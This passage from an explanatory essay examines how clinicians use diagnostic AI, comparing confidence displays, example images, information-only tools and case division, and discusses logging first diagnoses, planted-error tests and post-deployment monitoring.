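A doctor who sees only the diagnosis "pneumonia" can't tell a confident prediction from a marginal one. Stating the uncertainty should encourage her to check doubtful cases more carefully. Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment by Tschandl and others in which 302 clinicians judged photographs of skin lesions with AI support in one of three formats. The support improved their accuracy when it gave a confidence score for every relevant diagnosis, but not when it gave only the chance that the lesion was malignant or when it showed similar photographs with their diagnoses.

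Similarly, the developers of an AI system for diagnosing autism plan for its next version to show how certain it is. According to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system's suggestion was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong, and their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

The figures help only if they are well calibrated for the hospital's own patients. Khanna and colleagues' experiment suggested that showing an explanation beside them can undo the benefit.

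### Examples a clinician can compare

Another approach gives the clinician example images to check the AI's diagnosis against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a method that displays four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed the disease the AI predicts. If the AI reports fluid around the lungs, the doctor sees four clear examples of it and decides whether her patient's X-ray looks like them. The method is called 2-factor retrieval because two things must both go right. The AI has to retrieve suitable images, and the doctor has to recognise the resemblance.

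The researchers gave 12 chest X-rays to each of 69 physicians, 25 of whom were radiologists. Three X-rays came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with a diagnosis and a heat map, and three with a diagnosis and the four examples. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| What physicians saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
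| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The examples did not help physicians find the AI's errors. As in the study of skin diseases, the experiment could hardly have shown whether wrong advice did harm, because physicians without AI correctly diagnosed only 24% of the X-rays the AI got wrong.

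The design may also favour the AI's answer. Showing a doctor four examples of the predicted disease encourages her to look for similarities, and an X-ray of a different disease may have some of the same features. A fairer comparison would include examples of the most likely alternative, so that she could judge which set the patient's X-ray resembles more. The examples may be most useful to doctors who are unsure. When physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, they were right about 30% of the time with the examples, compared with 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map.

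### Information without a recommendation

Withholding an AI's recommendation from clinicians prevents them from deferring to it. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project, Shared CAIRE, in which 21 clinicians held mock consultations with actors. They had to decide whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin or whether a pregnant woman should have a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance. Each clinician tried three of six arrangements, which ranged from no AI to a chatbot that agreed a decision with the patient before the clinician saw it.

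The clinicians generally preferred an AI that picked out relevant information, such as the risk that the womb would tear during labour, without recommending anything. They said that recommendations gave black-and-white answers to complicated questions and could overlook what mattered to the patient. In one scenario, a clinician complained that the AI had not taken into account the woman's traumatic previous delivery. The clinicians also expected to be blamed if they rejected a recommendation and the patient was harmed.

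Lawton and colleagues therefore advise health services to buy tools that only give information, at least until the law on defective products makes developers share liability. They studied what clinicians liked and why, but not how many patients received the right treatment, and the tool clinicians prefer may not be the one that makes them most accurate.

The advice is also harder to apply to diagnosis than to treatment. The risk of a tear is one of several things to weigh before a caesarean, whereas "pneumonia, 80%" is close to a verdict even if it is labelled as information. Under a stricter version, the software would report only findings, such as a white patch in the right lung and a heart of normal size. That would protect the doctor's independence, but it would also withhold the AI's diagnosis from her. Where the software clearly outperforms clinicians, as MAI-DxO did on Microsoft's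 cases, patients could lose more from this than they gain.

### Dividing the cases

A hospital can avoid ill-considered agreement altogether by giving some cases to the AI and the rest to clinicians, with neither reviewing the other's cases. Under a strict division, clinicians would not see the AI's advice on the cases they handle, though they may under Rajpurkar's proposal, described earlier.

In the earlier example, the AI is confident about 70 of 100 patients and gets 68 of them right. It would get 22 of the other 30 right, so a clinician who diagnoses those 30 without advice must get more than 22 right to do better than the AI would alone. She may well fall short, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If she gets 20 right, the total is 88, which is better than the 86 she achieved by reviewing every case but worse than the AI's 90.

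The hospital should therefore give each case to whichever is likely to judge it better, the clinician or the AI, and that isn't always the AI when its confidence is high. Patients who need a physical examination, for example, should go to a clinician. The hospital would still need to check a random sample of the cases the AI handles to catch its confident errors. Clinicians might also become worse at recognising normal X-rays if they rarely see them.

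In a less strict arrangement, the clinician and the AI diagnose every patient separately, and their disagreements go to another physician, as under Kempt and Nagel's rule. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, simulated eight ways of combining 12 radiologists' readings of knee scans with two AI models. Cabitza and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that a team can do well even when its software is less accurate than the average physician.

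### Recording what the AI changed

None of these remedies works reliably enough for a hospital to adopt it without measuring the results. To measure them, the hospital needs to record the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's advice, the final decision and, when it becomes known, the correct diagnosis. The record that Berz proposes for negligence cases covers the advice and the clinician's response to it but not her first diagnosis, so it can't show whether the AI changed her mind.

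Here is an invented log of eight breathless patients.

| Patient | First diagnosis | AI's advice | Final decision | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Both right |
| 2 | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Helpful change |
| 3 | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Harmful change |
| 4 | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Heart failure | AI error caught |
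| 5 | COPD | Heart failure | COPD | Heart failure | Right advice rejected |
| 6 | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart failure | Helpful change |
| 7 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Both wrong |
| 8 | COPD | COPD | COPD | COPD | Both right |

The AI led the doctor to change her diagnosis three times, twice for the better and once for the worse, so she went from four right answers to five. The AI alone also got five right. Her final say didn't change that total because she caught one of its errors but rejected one of its right answers. A log of her final decisions alone would show only that she agreed with the AI in six of the eight cases.

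Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, similarly argue that researchers should judge AI by the decisions it changes, not by accuracy alone. But these changes can be rare. In Cabitza and colleagues' experiments, the AI changed about 1 decision in 20 on the knee scans and 3 in 20 on the ECGs, and just under half of the changes were for the worse. To estimate the share of harmful changes to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 385 changes. At a rate of 1 in 20, that would take about 7,700 patients, so the hospital would have to pool results from many clinicians.

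The right answer may also take months to emerge, or never emerge if nobody follows up with the patient. The hospital can see at once, however, when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the AI's advice. A sudden rise in these disagreements gives the hospital a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show who is wrong. Such a rise would probably have exposed the failing software in the heart-sound trial. Tracking disagreements would not expose errors that the doctor and the AI share, as with patient 7.

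Recording a first diagnosis for every patient takes time. Cabitza and colleagues recommend the human-first order when a hospital introduces AI and at regular intervals afterwards, even though their readers were more accurate when the AI went first. Using that order for a random sample of patients would serve the same purpose. But for the doctor who signs 200 AI reports an hour, reading even 20 of them unaided, at a minute each, would take a third of her time.

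### Oversight once the software is in use

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) suggests a more direct test, planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. A hospital could use old cases so that no patient receives the wrong treatment. It would also need to include correct advice, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The results for any one doctor would still be imprecise. If she caught 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

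Few hospitals seem to have formal arrangements for this kind of oversight. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software afterwards. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention.

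*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says hospitals should monitor calibration, override rates, false alarms, patients' outcomes, and results for different groups of patients and types of equipment. It also says hospitals must be able to suspend the software or return to an earlier version. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action, how to check calibration when confirmed diagnoses arrive late, and how to measure over-reliance alongside the usual results.

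An override rate is particularly easy to misread because it might fall when the software improves or when clinicians stop checking it. Only the first diagnoses and planted errors can distinguish between these causes.
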